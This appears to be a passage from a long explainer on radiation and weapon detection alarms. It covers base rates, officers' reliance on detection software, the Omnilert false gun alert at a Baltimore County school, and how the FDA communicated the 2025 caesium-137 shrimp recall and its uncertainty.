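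The second step is to apply the base rate. The portal has a Pd of 0.9 and a Pfa of 0.001. The table shows the odds that an average alarm is real, multiplied by 11.5, for three possible base rates.

| Vehicles that carry a hazard | Average alarm is real | This alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 98 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 970 |

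The chance of a hazard varies by a factor of about 90 because nobody knows the base rate, but this alarm is always 10 to 12 times as likely to be real as an average one. An agency can therefore define its alarm levels by that ratio, which it can measure in tests, without implying that it knows the base rate precisely. Here, level 3 covers alarms that are 5 to 50 times as likely to be real as an average one.

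The display could then read as follows.

| Part of the display | Text |
|---|---|
| Level | "GAMMA ALARM: LEVEL 3 OF 4. About ten times as likely as an average alarm to be a hazard." |
| Action | "Hold the vehicle and send it to secondary inspection." |
| Number | "Out of 1,000 alarms like this one, about 10 are real. The true number could be anywhere from 1 to 100." |
| Candidates | "Caesium-137 (best fit) or cobalt-60. Both are industrial sources, and neither is expected in ceramic tiles." |
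| Reason for the doubt | "Short measurement with few counts." |
| Next check | "Find where the reading is strongest. Take a long measurement there with the handheld identifier." |

The display omits the raw score because officers could mistake it for a probability. It shows the level in words and figures so that it remains clear on a black-and-white printout. Every level, including the lowest, should tell the officer to inspect the vehicle, because a low-level alarm does not mean the vehicle is safe. The agency should test the display with its own officers before relying on it, since none of the alarm experiments above involved hazards nearly this rare.

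The officer then uses the handheld result to update the probability. Suppose that, on vehicles with this kind of alarm, the handheld reports an industrial source in 90 per cent of real cases and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If it reports one here, the likelihood ratio is 90, and the chance of a hazard rises from 1 in 98 to about 1 in 2. Even with the lowest base rate in the table, the chance would be about 1 in 12, so the officer should keep holding the vehicle and call a specialist.

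If the handheld does not identify an industrial source, the chance falls to about 1 in 960. That is still slightly higher than for an average alarm before inspection, which the officer would also have to resolve. The display should therefore keep the alarm open until the officer finds its cause.

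## Training operators and checking whether their reliance is right

Even when a display gives officers the right information, the agency has to check whether they use it well, by comparing their decisions with the detector's advice and with what was actually in the vehicle. Asking officers how much they trust the equipment is easier but doesn't measure how well they use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments in which people received advice from AI. They point out that one person may trust a system just because it tends to agree with them, while another may distrust it but have to follow it anyway. The agency can't tell from either attitude whether the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*.

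### Measuring reliance from a log

The log has to cover a decision that officers are free to make. Responses to portal alarms are unsuitable because officers must resolve every confirmed alarm, so inspecting a truckload of tiles after one isn't evidence that an officer over-trusts the portal. A better choice is the decision at the end of secondary inspection, when identification software might recommend releasing the vehicle or holding it for a specialist.

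Take an invented exercise with 200 such cases, for which the trainers know the right answers. The software is right in 170 of them.

| | Officer followed the software | Officer overruled it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Software wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |

*Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer followed, here 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. *Under-reliance* is the share of right recommendations that the officer overruled, here 10 of 170, or 6 per cent. The officer followed 160 right recommendations and overruled 12 wrong ones, so 172 of the 200 final decisions were correct. The *joint accuracy* is therefore 86 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the software alone.

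The officer corrected 12 of the software's errors but introduced 10 new ones, so the gain of one percentage point could easily be chance. The over-reliance figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 errors, with a 95 per cent interval of 41 to 77 per cent. To measure over-reliance well, trainers need many cases in which the software is wrong.

Joint accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose 25 of the software's errors were needless holds and five were releases of vehicles with real sources. The officer accepted 13 of the needless holds and all five of the releases. The officer also overruled correct advice, holding eight harmless vehicles and releasing two with sources.

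| | Needless holds | Sources released | Total loss, if releasing a source is as bad as 100 needless holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 25 | 5 | 525 |
| Officer with software | 21 | 7 | 721 |

The officer made the decisions slightly more accurate but the losses much larger. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a measure that would capture this. It subtracts the team's total reward from the total that the best possible decisions would have earned. Perfect decisions would have lost nothing in this exercise, so the officer's distance from perfect calibration is 721.

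### Why the measures disagree

The log does not show what the officer would have decided alone. If the officer had already reached the same wrong answer as the software, the software may not have influenced the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore warns that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person's first decision and the advice agree.

Suppose, then, that the officer wrote down a decision in each of the 200 cases before seeing the recommendation.

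| First decision | Software | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 140 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |

Raees and Papangelis find three ways of scoring such records. The *traditional view*, used in ten of the 22 studies, compares only the advice and the final decision, as in the first table. The *appropriateness view*, also used in ten studies, counts only cases in which the first decision and the advice differed. The *dominance view*, used in two studies, classifies whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision, and includes cases in which the first decision and the advice agreed.

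The formulas in the review's appendix are different again. They divide each kind of error by the total number of disagreements, which is 48 here.

| Scoring method | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 170 (6%) |
| Appropriateness view | 6 of 18 (33%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Formulas in the review's appendix | 6 of 48 (13%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

Over-trust is the main problem in the first row and under-trust in the last, even though the officer and the decisions are the same. Anyone who reports a rate of over-reliance should therefore state how they calculated it.

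The appropriateness view is the most useful for training an individual because it isolates the effect of the advice. But it leaves out the 12 cases in which the officer and the software made the same mistake, and an agency worried about missed sources should care about those most. Teaching the officer to be more sceptical of the software would not prevent these mistakes, since the officer was wrong without its help. The officer needs another source of information, such as a specialist.

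*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats each case as a choice between the human's recommendation and the AI's. It distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from *discrimination loss*, which is caused by following it in the wrong cases.

A rough version of this calculation can be applied to the 48 disagreements. The software was right in 30 of them, and the officer followed it in 26. Someone who also followed it 26 times, but only when it was right, would have made 44 correct decisions. The officer made 32. So of the officer's 16 errors, four come from following the software too rarely and 12 from choosing the wrong cases. This standard is harsh because it uses hindsight, and some errors leave no clue that an officer could notice.

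The same paper gives two possible causes of discrimination loss. People may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, in which case they need better information about its accuracy. Or they may misjudge how likely they are to be right themselves, in which case it would help to tell them how well people usually do on the task.

### Practice with failures and feedback

If officers over-trust the software, an obvious remedy is to let them see it fail during training. Ordinary experience with a good detector may not be enough to correct their trust. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people flew a simulated aircraft with an alarm system that was 87, 98 or 99.7 per cent reliable at helping them watch for faults. People with highly reliable alarms detected fewer of the faults that the system missed,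 and this was still true after three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

The evidence is mixed, since other studies that Onnasch and colleagues cite found that people adapted almost perfectly. It also doesn't justify using a less reliable detector. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Wickens and Dixon found that people and alarms together performed better as the alarms became more reliable. When reliability fell below about 70 per cent, people using the alarms did worse than people with no automation.

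Onnasch and colleagues tested 65 students who monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Four groups had alarms that caught between 69 and 94 per cent of the failures, and all four did better at monitoring than a group with no alarms. But the group with the least reliable alarms had to pay more attention to the gauges and did worse at another task. Teaching officers to double-check when a detector is silent will similarly take attention away from their other work.

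Onnasch and colleagues cite Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), among others, as evidence that even a single failure can harm users' trust and affect what they do. Practice with failures can therefore have a strong effect on officers, but it could also make them trust the software too little. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression of the AI among the conditions that made reliance less appropriate. It is probably safer to show officers the software working normally before introducing wrong isotope names, "unknown" results and missed sources.

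Trainers should measure both over-reliance and under-reliance before and after training. Suppose training cuts an officer's over-reliance in the 200-case exercise from 60 to 30 per cent but raises under-reliance from 6 to 20 per cent. The officer would make nine fewer errors from over-reliance but 24 more from under-reliance.

Telling people the outcome of each decision also helps them adjust. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) ran laboratory experiments in which people searched images for threats while doing a tracking task. Participants used the feedback after each trial to adapt their responses to alarms and to silence separately, and moved closer to the theoretically best strategy. Those who were also told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster, which is a reason to give officers that information at the start of training.

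### When real hazards almost never occur

Officers at a port can't learn this way from real hazards. At the invented seaport, with eight alarms a shift and one in 22,000 of them real, an officer who works 220 shifts a year would get a real alarm about once every 12 years. The rest of the time, a harmless truck drives off whether or not the officer inspected it carefully. An officer who carelessly releases a real source will probably never hear about it.

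Weapon scanners in schools have the same problem. In Baltimore's city high schools, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for about 30 per cent of them, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That would be roughly 750,000 alerts over a 180-day school year, yet the school system reported that the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous year. They may have missed some, since the US Federal Trade Commission had alleged that the manufacturer's scanners missed weapons in schools in several instances.

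One solution is to insert test targets into ordinary work. In airport X-ray screening, software can add an image of a weapon to the image of a real bag and then show the screener whether they caught it. For radiation detection, the test could use a licensed source under safe conditions or a simulated reading on the officer's instrument.

Test targets also change how often officers find something when they check an alarm. If the port added one test for every 100 ordinary alarms, and one in 22,000 ordinary alarms was a real hazard, there would be 220 tests for each real hazard. Officers would then find something in about one alarm in 100, which may make them less likely to miss rare targets. But more than 99 per cent of the "hazards" they found would be tests, so an officer who finds a real source may assume it is another test and respond too casually.

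To prevent this, officers should complete every step of the response before anyone tells them it was a test. The supervisor needs a reliable way to stop a test from reaching outside responders as a real emergency. The agency should also leave tests out of its alarm statistics and tell officers roughly how often tests occur, so that they don't mistake the test rate for the real odds.

One test per 100 alarms gives little information about any one officer. An officer would have to find the target in 29 out of 29 tests to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they find at least 90 per cent of targets. At eight alarms a shift, 29 tests would take about 360 shifts, or more than a year and a half. It is quicker to combine the results of a whole team, or to test individuals in simulator sessions with many more targets.

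### Cross-checks, first judgements and tailored advice

Officers can also catch the detector's errors by checking its advice against other information. Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier studies found, as the chemical-plant experiments did, that people checked less often when the automation performed better. An agency can counter this by requiring a second person to review a fixed share of the results that officers accepted. The reviewer should work from the raw data without seeing the first verdict. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists second opinions among the interventions that had a positive effect.

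Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. This is one form of *cognitive forcing*, a group of techniques that interrupt quick acceptance. The review also lists this group as helpful. However, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide first, mainly to measure reliance, so most can't show whether deciding first improves decisions. Nearly all also tested lay people, often online, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews or classifying birds.

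Radiation officers can't sense gamma rays, so they need an instrument to judge the hazard. But they can read the cargo papers, talk to the driver and write down the most likely cause of the alarm before the handheld detector identifies an isotope. If the papers list clothing and the officer has written "no obvious cause", but the detector then identifies a medical isotope, the officer should ask questions about the driver instead of allowing an immediate release.

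A third possibility is to tell people when to trust the advice. Henrique and Santos do this with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns from rewards which choice is best in which circumstances. It uses the details of a case and the opinions of the human and the AI to estimate the best answer, then marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust. On data from three earlier studies, following its estimates would have earned 10 to 38 per cent more reward than the original participants earned. But they calculated this afterwards, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested how people would respond to the marks during real decisions.

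The method suits rare hazards poorly because it has to learn from outcomes. If one alarm in 22,000 is real and every correct answer earns the same reward, an algorithm that always advised officers to distrust the alarm would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Developers would have to penalise missed hazards much more heavily and supply enough test cases for the algorithm to learn what hazards look like.

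### Handing a verdict along the chain

An operator's correct verdict doesn't help if it doesn't reach the people who act on the alarm. On 20 October 2025, an AI system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun. Police handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old at gunpoint, although safety staff had already cancelled the alert.

The system, Omnilert, searches images from the district's cameras for firearms. The company's monitoring team reviewed the image and passed it on because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). The table follows the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

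| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

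The district's reviewers caught the error within two minutes, but the principal acted on the original alert 11 minutes later. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them from the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message and enlarged the image, which could cause a user to miss the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

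The procedure was also unclear. Under the district's rules, other administrators receive alerts only for awareness, and the central safety staff decide whether to call the police. Yet a district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, and later clarified that administrators should work directly with the central staff. The district said it had trained its administrators but supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify this.

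Four students sued the district, the police and the company in November 2026. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the district had said she did not know about it. The inspector general's findings fit the district's account, but they are based partly on what the principal told investigators. The complaint also alleges that the alert had a 90 per cent confidence rating, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on these claims. If the rating existed, staff would have been wrong to read it as a 90 per cent chance of a gun, because fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts required a call to the police.

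The information became more alarming as people passed it on. The reviewers had seen a possible gun and ruled it out, but the officers who arrived were looking for a person with a weapon. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, as WMAR-2 News reported in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

Anyone should be able to ask to reopen a cancelled alarm, but the request should go to the person who cancelled it or whoever has taken over from them. Omnilert said in a later statement to WMAR-2 News for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which goes too far because reviewers can be wrong and new evidence can appear. Someone who sees an immediate danger with their own eyes should still call for help at once, and should report what they saw rather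 than repeat the old alert.

A radiation alarm can pass through just as many hands, from the officer to a specialist, a supervisor and sometimes the local police. Each message should give the current status and the remaining doubt, and it should replace the previous message on the screen instead of arriving separately. For the truck in the previous section, whose handheld reading raised the chance of a hazard to about 1 in 2, the message could read:

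> "Alarm 0417, lane 3. Status at 14:32: OPEN. The handheld identified an industrial source that does not match the cargo papers. The chance of a hazard is about 1 in 2. The vehicle is on hold. The duty specialist will decide by 15:00. Check the current status with the duty specialist before you act on this message or pass it on."

### A checklist for the supervisor

- Log the software's advice, the officer's decision and the confirmed cause whenever the officer has a real choice.
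- Report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, with the number of cases and the definition. Count released sources separately from needless holds.
- Ask officers to write down the likeliest cause of an alarm before they see the software's answer.
- Include the software's failures in practice sessions, and measure both error rates before and after.
- Tell officers what caused each alarm.
- Use test targets, keep them out of the alarm statistics, and require the full response until you reveal the test.
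- Have a second person review a fixed share of accepted results without seeing the first verdict.
- Send alerts only to people who have something to do about them, and show all of them the same current status.
- Name one person on each shift who can cancel or reopen an alarm, and make sure that outside responders can reach that person.
- Rehearse a cancelled alarm at least twice a year, including once outside normal hours, and record who attended.
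- Repeat the reliance exercise whenever the software or its alarm threshold changes.

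## Telling the public what has been detected and how sure it is

An officer who doubts an alarm can measure again, read the cargo papers or call a specialist, but a shopper who hears that inspectors have found radioactive shrimp usually gets only one message. The shopper can't check it, because people can't sense radiation and few own a detector. The shopper mainly wants to know whether to eat the shrimp in the freezer, but the message may give the amount of radioactivity in becquerels, a unit most people have never used.

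### The parts of a message

A sound message answers five questions, in this order:

1. What did the agency measure? It should name the material, the place and the amount, because "radiation detected at the port" could describe a load of tiles.
2. How does the amount compare with the normal background, and with the level at which authorities advise action? Readers need both, since a reading can be ten times the background and still be far below the action level.
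3. What does the agency not know yet?
4. What should people do? If the answer is "nothing", the message should include that too.
5. When will the next update come?

This order suits a notice that people can read at leisure. If they have to act within minutes, the instruction should come first.

Most of these parts appear in two official guides. *Communicating Radiation Risks* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2007, updated 2022) tells emergency responders who have to speak to the press to work out what they know and don't know, what the public should do, and when they will give the next update. The European guide, *Guidance on communicating about uncertainties in nuclear emergency management* (Perko, Benighaus and colleagues, 2020), came from the CONFIDENCE research project. Its template for a text message has a warning, the event and place, the uncertainty ("Release of radioactivity not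 yet confirmed"), an instruction, a link for updates and the sender's name.

The templates are weakest at the comparison. The European text message has no comparison at all. EPA suggests telling people how many times lower the radiation is than the amount that could cause radiation sickness. That comparison helps when people fear immediate illness, but it would make almost any contaminated food look harmless, because the concern with food is a small extra risk of cancer over many years.

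EPA should also correct its sample statement on cancer, which says that about 99 per cent of a population "would not get cancer" after a whole-body dose of 100 millisieverts (mSv, a unit that measures dose by the harm it can do). Taken literally, this is false, because roughly one American in five dies of cancer anyway. The statement should say that about 99 per cent would not get cancer *because of the dose*.

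### Which advice rests on studies

Both guides mix tested advice with professional habit, and a reader can't easily tell them apart.

| Advice | Guide | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Give three key messages, in 27 words or nine seconds | EPA | The word and time limits are what news media usually quote. For the limit of three, EPA cites work by Vincent Covello, the consultant whose principles it follows. |
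| Keep a text message to about 200 characters | European | Workshops in several countries, where opinions on the ideal message varied widely |
| Support the message with a few precise numbers | European | A survey experiment in Belgium |
| Explain the measurement to people while they wait for it | European | Experience after an accident in Belgium |
| Write "drink only bottled water", not "don't drink tap water" | European | The guide reports no test |

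The 200-character limit is hard to meet. The European guide's own sample phrases total about 240 characters when joined. The workshops collected opinions about messages, and Perko and colleagues call for experiments with more people and in stressful conditions.

The Belgian experiment was part of a face-to-face survey of 1,086 people in 2017 and 2018. Dutch speakers read a news article about the safety of food from Fukushima, the site of Japan's 2011 nuclear accident. The article supported its claim with numbers, a personal testimony or both. Readers found the version with only numbers more effective than the other two and accepted its message more readily. People who read any of the three versions also perceived less risk than a control group, but this finding is weaker because the controls came from the French-speaking half of the survey, and the two language groups may have already differed.

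The guide suggests adding testimonies to the numbers when the threat is nearby. This is a guess, since the experiment was about food from the other side of the world.

The advice on waiting rooms comes from Fleurus, a Belgian town where a release of radioactive iodine in 2008 led to two days of measurements on residents. Many were pregnant women or parents with young children, and they waited for hours. Most didn't know what radioactive iodine was, and a recurring worry was that the measurement itself would expose them to radiation. The experts later concluded that they should have prepared explanations as part of the measurement plan. Nobody compared waiting rooms with and without leaflets, but the questions people asked are good evidence of what they needed to know.

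### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often leave uncertainty out because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known tests of this fear: four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

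In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the figure and a vague statement that there was some uncertainty around it and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

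| Message | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust was not significantly lower than that of people who saw the number alone. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

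Pooling all four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range reduced trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the source barely changed with a range (0.03) and fell a little with a vague statement (0.21). The fourth experiment used migration figures, a contested subject in Britain. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in every format, but they did not react worse to the uncertainty than other participants did.

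Small differences in format seem to matter. In the third experiment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but "116,000 (±99,000)" did, and so did a range with no central figure. In the fourth, the ± format did not significantly reduce trust, so the evidence against it is weak. Adding the words "an estimated" before 116,000 did not make readers think the number was less certain.

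The main result held up in a much larger study. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. All read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care, and some also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)". The range slightly lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the number but not of its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty could lower both. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, ranges did equally little harm to trust when the figures were forecasts of deaths.

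Kerr and colleagues, however, cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier research on environmental risks, 25 to 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An agency that publishes ranges should expect some people to think worse of it.

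None of these experiments put people in fear of radiation, and they measured ratings straight after reading, not whether anyone followed advice. A small loss of trust in the number isn't necessarily bad, because readers should rely less on a figure that could be far from the true value. More worryingly, people in the second experiment hardly distinguished narrow ranges from wide ones. Without context, they probably couldn't tell whether a range was wide enough to matter. A hazard message can supply that context by giving the action level next to the range, so readers can see whether the whole range lies below it.

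These results cast some doubt on the European guide's advice to use hedging words such as "likely", "may" and "not certain". On this evidence, a single word may go unnoticed and a vague sentence may reduce trust, so a range is better wherever one exists. Often none does, as when an agency doesn't know where contamination came from. The agency can still say exactly what information is missing and when it expects to have it. In one experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe, telling people that an estimate of national income was likely to be revised as new information arrived did not reduce their trust in its source, which is mildly encouraging for this approach.

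### Maps and firm advice from uncertain forecasts

After a release into the air, officials may have to give advice before anyone has measured much on the ground. Modellers can run a forecast 100 times with slightly different winds and release sizes, and count the runs in which each district exceeds the action level. If one district exceeds it in 30 runs, a map could label that district "30 per cent", but residents might think that contamination will cover 30 per cent of the district, or that they will receive 30 per cent of a dangerous dose. A map with one sharp boundary is easier to read but hides the uncertainty from people just outside the line. A map showing the public what to do in each district is probably safer, with the probabilities available to those who want them.

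Perko and colleagues advise officials to aim for decisions that are robust to the uncertainties. A simple way to measure robustness is to count the share of runs in which the advice is right. If staying indoors for a day is the best advice in 95 of the 100 runs, officials can give it firmly while admitting that they don't know where the material will land.

In the United States, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which issues expert guidance on radiation, has a committee to develop ways to express uncertainty to the people who decide on protective actions. The committee's web page, *SC 3-4*, was last modified in June 2025. It describes a proposed report, for which NCRP still had to seek funding, and lists no publication. Covello is a member, and the committee intends to draw on the CONFIDENCE project, so its report may well start from the same advice as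 the two existing guides.

### Caesium-137 in imported shrimp

The August 2025 shrimp recall, mentioned in the first section, shows how hard it is to explain a detection that is real but small. After CBP's detections at the four ports, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the safety of most US food, tested five shrimp products from the Indonesian firm PT. Bahari Makmur Sejati and found caesium-137 only in the breaded shrimp.

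*FDA Response to Imported Foods Potentially Contaminated with Cesium-137* (2025) reports that the shrimp contained about 68 becquerels per kilogram (one becquerel, or Bq, is one radioactive decay per second). FDA's *derived intervention level*, the concentration at which it considers protective measures, is 1,200 Bq/kg, nearly 18 times as high. A fuller version of the notice, reposted in food-safety lawyer Bill Marler's *Radioactive Shrimp Recalled*, gives the result as 68.48 ± 8.25 Bq/kg. Even a true value three times that margin above the estimate would be about 93 Bq/kg, less than a twelfth of the intervention level.

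The level of 1,200 is not a boundary between safe and dangerous food. FDA's *Supporting Document for Guidance Levels for Radionuclides in Domestic and Imported Foods* (2004) derives it from a dose of 5 mSv. For an adult who eats 943 kilograms of food and drink a year, 30 per cent of it contaminated, with each becquerel of caesium-137 giving 0.000013 mSv, the concentration that leads to this dose is

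$$\frac{5}{0.3 \times 943 \times 0.000013} \approx 1{,}360 \text{ Bq/kg}$$

FDA averages this figure with the lower one for caesium-134, a related isotope, and rounds the result to 1,200. It estimates that a dose of 5 mSv would cause about one extra cancer death per 4,400 people. This estimate assumes risk falls in proportion to dose, but FDA acknowledges that the true risk at low doses could be higher, lower or zero.

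The same figures show that eating the shrimp would give a person a very small dose. In the diet survey that FDA used, the age group that ate the most fish averaged 8 kilograms a year. If all of that were shrimp at 68 Bq/kg, the dose would be 8 × 68 × 0.000013, or about 0.007 mSv, roughly 700 times less than 5 mSv.

In its public advisory of 20 August 2025, FDA told people to throw shrimp away, but it distinguished fairly well between what had been detected and how dangerous it was. It explained that shrimp at the measured level "would not pose an acute hazard", and that avoiding it would reduce exposure to low-level radiation that could affect health over a long period. The legal ground for the recall was FDA's separate conclusion that the firm appeared to have prepared, packed or held its shrimp in insanitary conditions in which it could have become contaminated.

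The shrimp in people's freezers came from shipments that had not set off an alarm. FDA did not know whether any contaminated shrimp had reached the shops, but a hurried reader could take its assurance about products that had "tested positive or alerted" to mean that none had. If one in five of the firm's containers were contaminated and the portals caught 90 per cent of those, about one in 41 of the containers that raised no alarm would still be contaminated.

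Laboratory tests have the same limitation. The version that Marler reposted warns that the four clean results did not rule out contamination, but the advisory of 20 August omits that warning. Because caesium-137 can be spread unevenly through a product, FDA's *Import Alert 99-51* (2026) generally does not accept clean test results alone as proof that a detained product is acceptable. If one bag in ten were contaminated, a test of five bags would miss the contamination 59 per cent of the time.

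Later messages were less careful. In September FDA reported a sample of cloves from another Indonesian firm at 732 Bq/kg, more than ten times the figure for the shrimp. People eat very little of any spice, so FDA's guidance is to divide such figures by ten before comparing them with the intervention level. That puts the cloves at about 6 per cent of the level, almost the same as the shrimp. The account for consumers gives the 732 figure without this explanation. When FDA announced that shrimp and spices from parts of Indonesia would need certificates, it wrote that CBP had detected "high levels" of caesium-137, without giving a figure or a comparison.

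The message also changed as others repeated it. FDA had advised people who suspected exposure to elevated levels to talk to their healthcare provider. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, told anyone who believed they had been exposed to "seek medical attention immediately", though FDA's measurements did not justify that urgency.

### Rewriting the notice

The August advisory contains nearly everything a shopper needs, but it opens by describing a violation of the Federal Food, Drug, & Cosmetic Act and puts the instruction to throw the shrimp away near the end. A version for shoppers could read as follows.

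> **Throw away three lots of Great Value frozen raw shrimp from Walmart.** The lot codes are 8005538-1, 8005539-1 and 8005540-1, all with a best-by date of 3/15/2027. We found caesium-137, a radioactive material, in one shipment of shrimp from the Indonesian company that supplied these lots. We stopped that shipment before it reached any shop. We estimate the amount at 68 becquerels per kilogram (range 60 to 77). Traces of caesium-137 exist in food and soil all over the world, but we did not expect to find this amount in shrimp. We consider protective measures for all food at 1,200 becquerels per kilogram, about 18 times the amount we found. Eating shrimp like this would not make you ill straight away. Eating it for years could slightly raise your risk of cancer, and you can easily avoid that. We have not found caesium-137 in any shrimp on sale, but our tests cannot rule it out. We do not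 yet know how it got into the shrimp. If you have already eaten some, nothing we have found suggests that you need urgent care. Talk to your doctor if you are worried. We will post an update at [web address] by [time and date], even if we have nothing new to report.

| FDA's advisory | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the firm's violation of the law | The headline gives the instruction | Many people read only the headline, and the legal ground doesn't affect what they should do. |
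| "approximately 68 Bq/kg" | The unit is in words, with an estimate and a range | In the trust experiments, a figure with a range did far less harm than a vague statement. |
| "Derived Intervention Level" | "We consider protective measures … at 1,200", with the ratio | Few readers know the term, and the ratio saves them a calculation. |
| No product that "tested positive or alerted" entered commerce | One sentence on the stopped shipment and another on the shrimp on sale | Readers could mistake the absence of an alarm for proof that the shrimp on sale was clean. |
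| "would not pose an acute hazard" | "would not make you ill straight away", followed by the long-term reason | Otherwise "below the level" and "throw it away" seem to contradict each other. |
| Advice for those who suspect exposure to "elevated levels" | Advice for anyone who has eaten the shrimp | Shoppers can't know the level, but they know what they ate. |
| Promises an update "as more information becomes available" | A time and date | People know when to look again, and silence until then doesn't worry them. |

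The range comes from the ± 8.25 in the other version of the notice, which doesn't give a confidence level, so the laboratory should confirm what the margin means before anyone prints this. The sentence on background would also be better with a typical figure for shrimp, which FDA's notices don't provide.

Promising regular updates would have committed FDA to months of work. FDA's *2025 Recalls of Frozen Shrimp Products Associated with Cesium-137 Contamination* (2025) includes a recall from 19 December, four months after the first notice. Both Indonesian firms were still on the import alert in June 2026.

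The rewrite is also untested. Perko and colleagues advise testing messages before using them widely, and even a rushed agency could show a draft to a dozen shoppers. It should ask them what they would do with the bag of shrimp in their freezer, and whether they think that shrimp is contaminated. The right answer to the second question is "probably not, but nobody has checked my bag". If most of them answer a plain yes or no, the draft needs more work.

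## False public alerts, their correction and their effect on later warnings

Inspectors in the shrimp case had found caesium-137, but sometimes an agency raises an alarm and then learns that there was no danger. The detector may have been wrong, it may have correctly detected something harmless, or someone may have sent the alert by mistake. The public sees an alarm followed by a retraction in all three cases, although what the agency has to withdraw is different in each.

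| What went wrong | Example | What to withdraw | What the agency must know first | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector was wrong | BioWatch, United States, 2003–2014 | The claim that the hazard was present | The result of a better test on the same sample | The detector or its software |
| The reading was right but harmless | Sellafield, England, 2014 | The suspicion of a leak, but not the reading | What caused the reading | How quickly staff can recognise natural causes |
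| Someone sent the alert by mistake | Pickering, Canada, 2020 | The whole alert | That nobody had reported an emergency | The procedure for sending alerts |

A correction that gives the wrong cause can also do harm. If an agency blames an accurate reading on a monitor fault, people will have less reason to believe the monitor next time, and nobody will repair a faulty monitor if the agency attributes its readings to natural background.

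### A harmless reading at Sellafield

During the night before 31 January 2014, an air monitor at Sellafield, a large nuclear reprocessing site in north-west England, registered raised radioactivity. The operating company told non-essential staff to stay at home. The monitor stood near a perimeter fence, and nobody knew the cause for several hours, Goldsmith reported in *British nuclear plant says radiation alert caused by natural radon gas*. The UK energy department could only say that it had "no reason to believe" the event was more serious than the company had reported, according to DW's *High radiation at UK plant* (2014).

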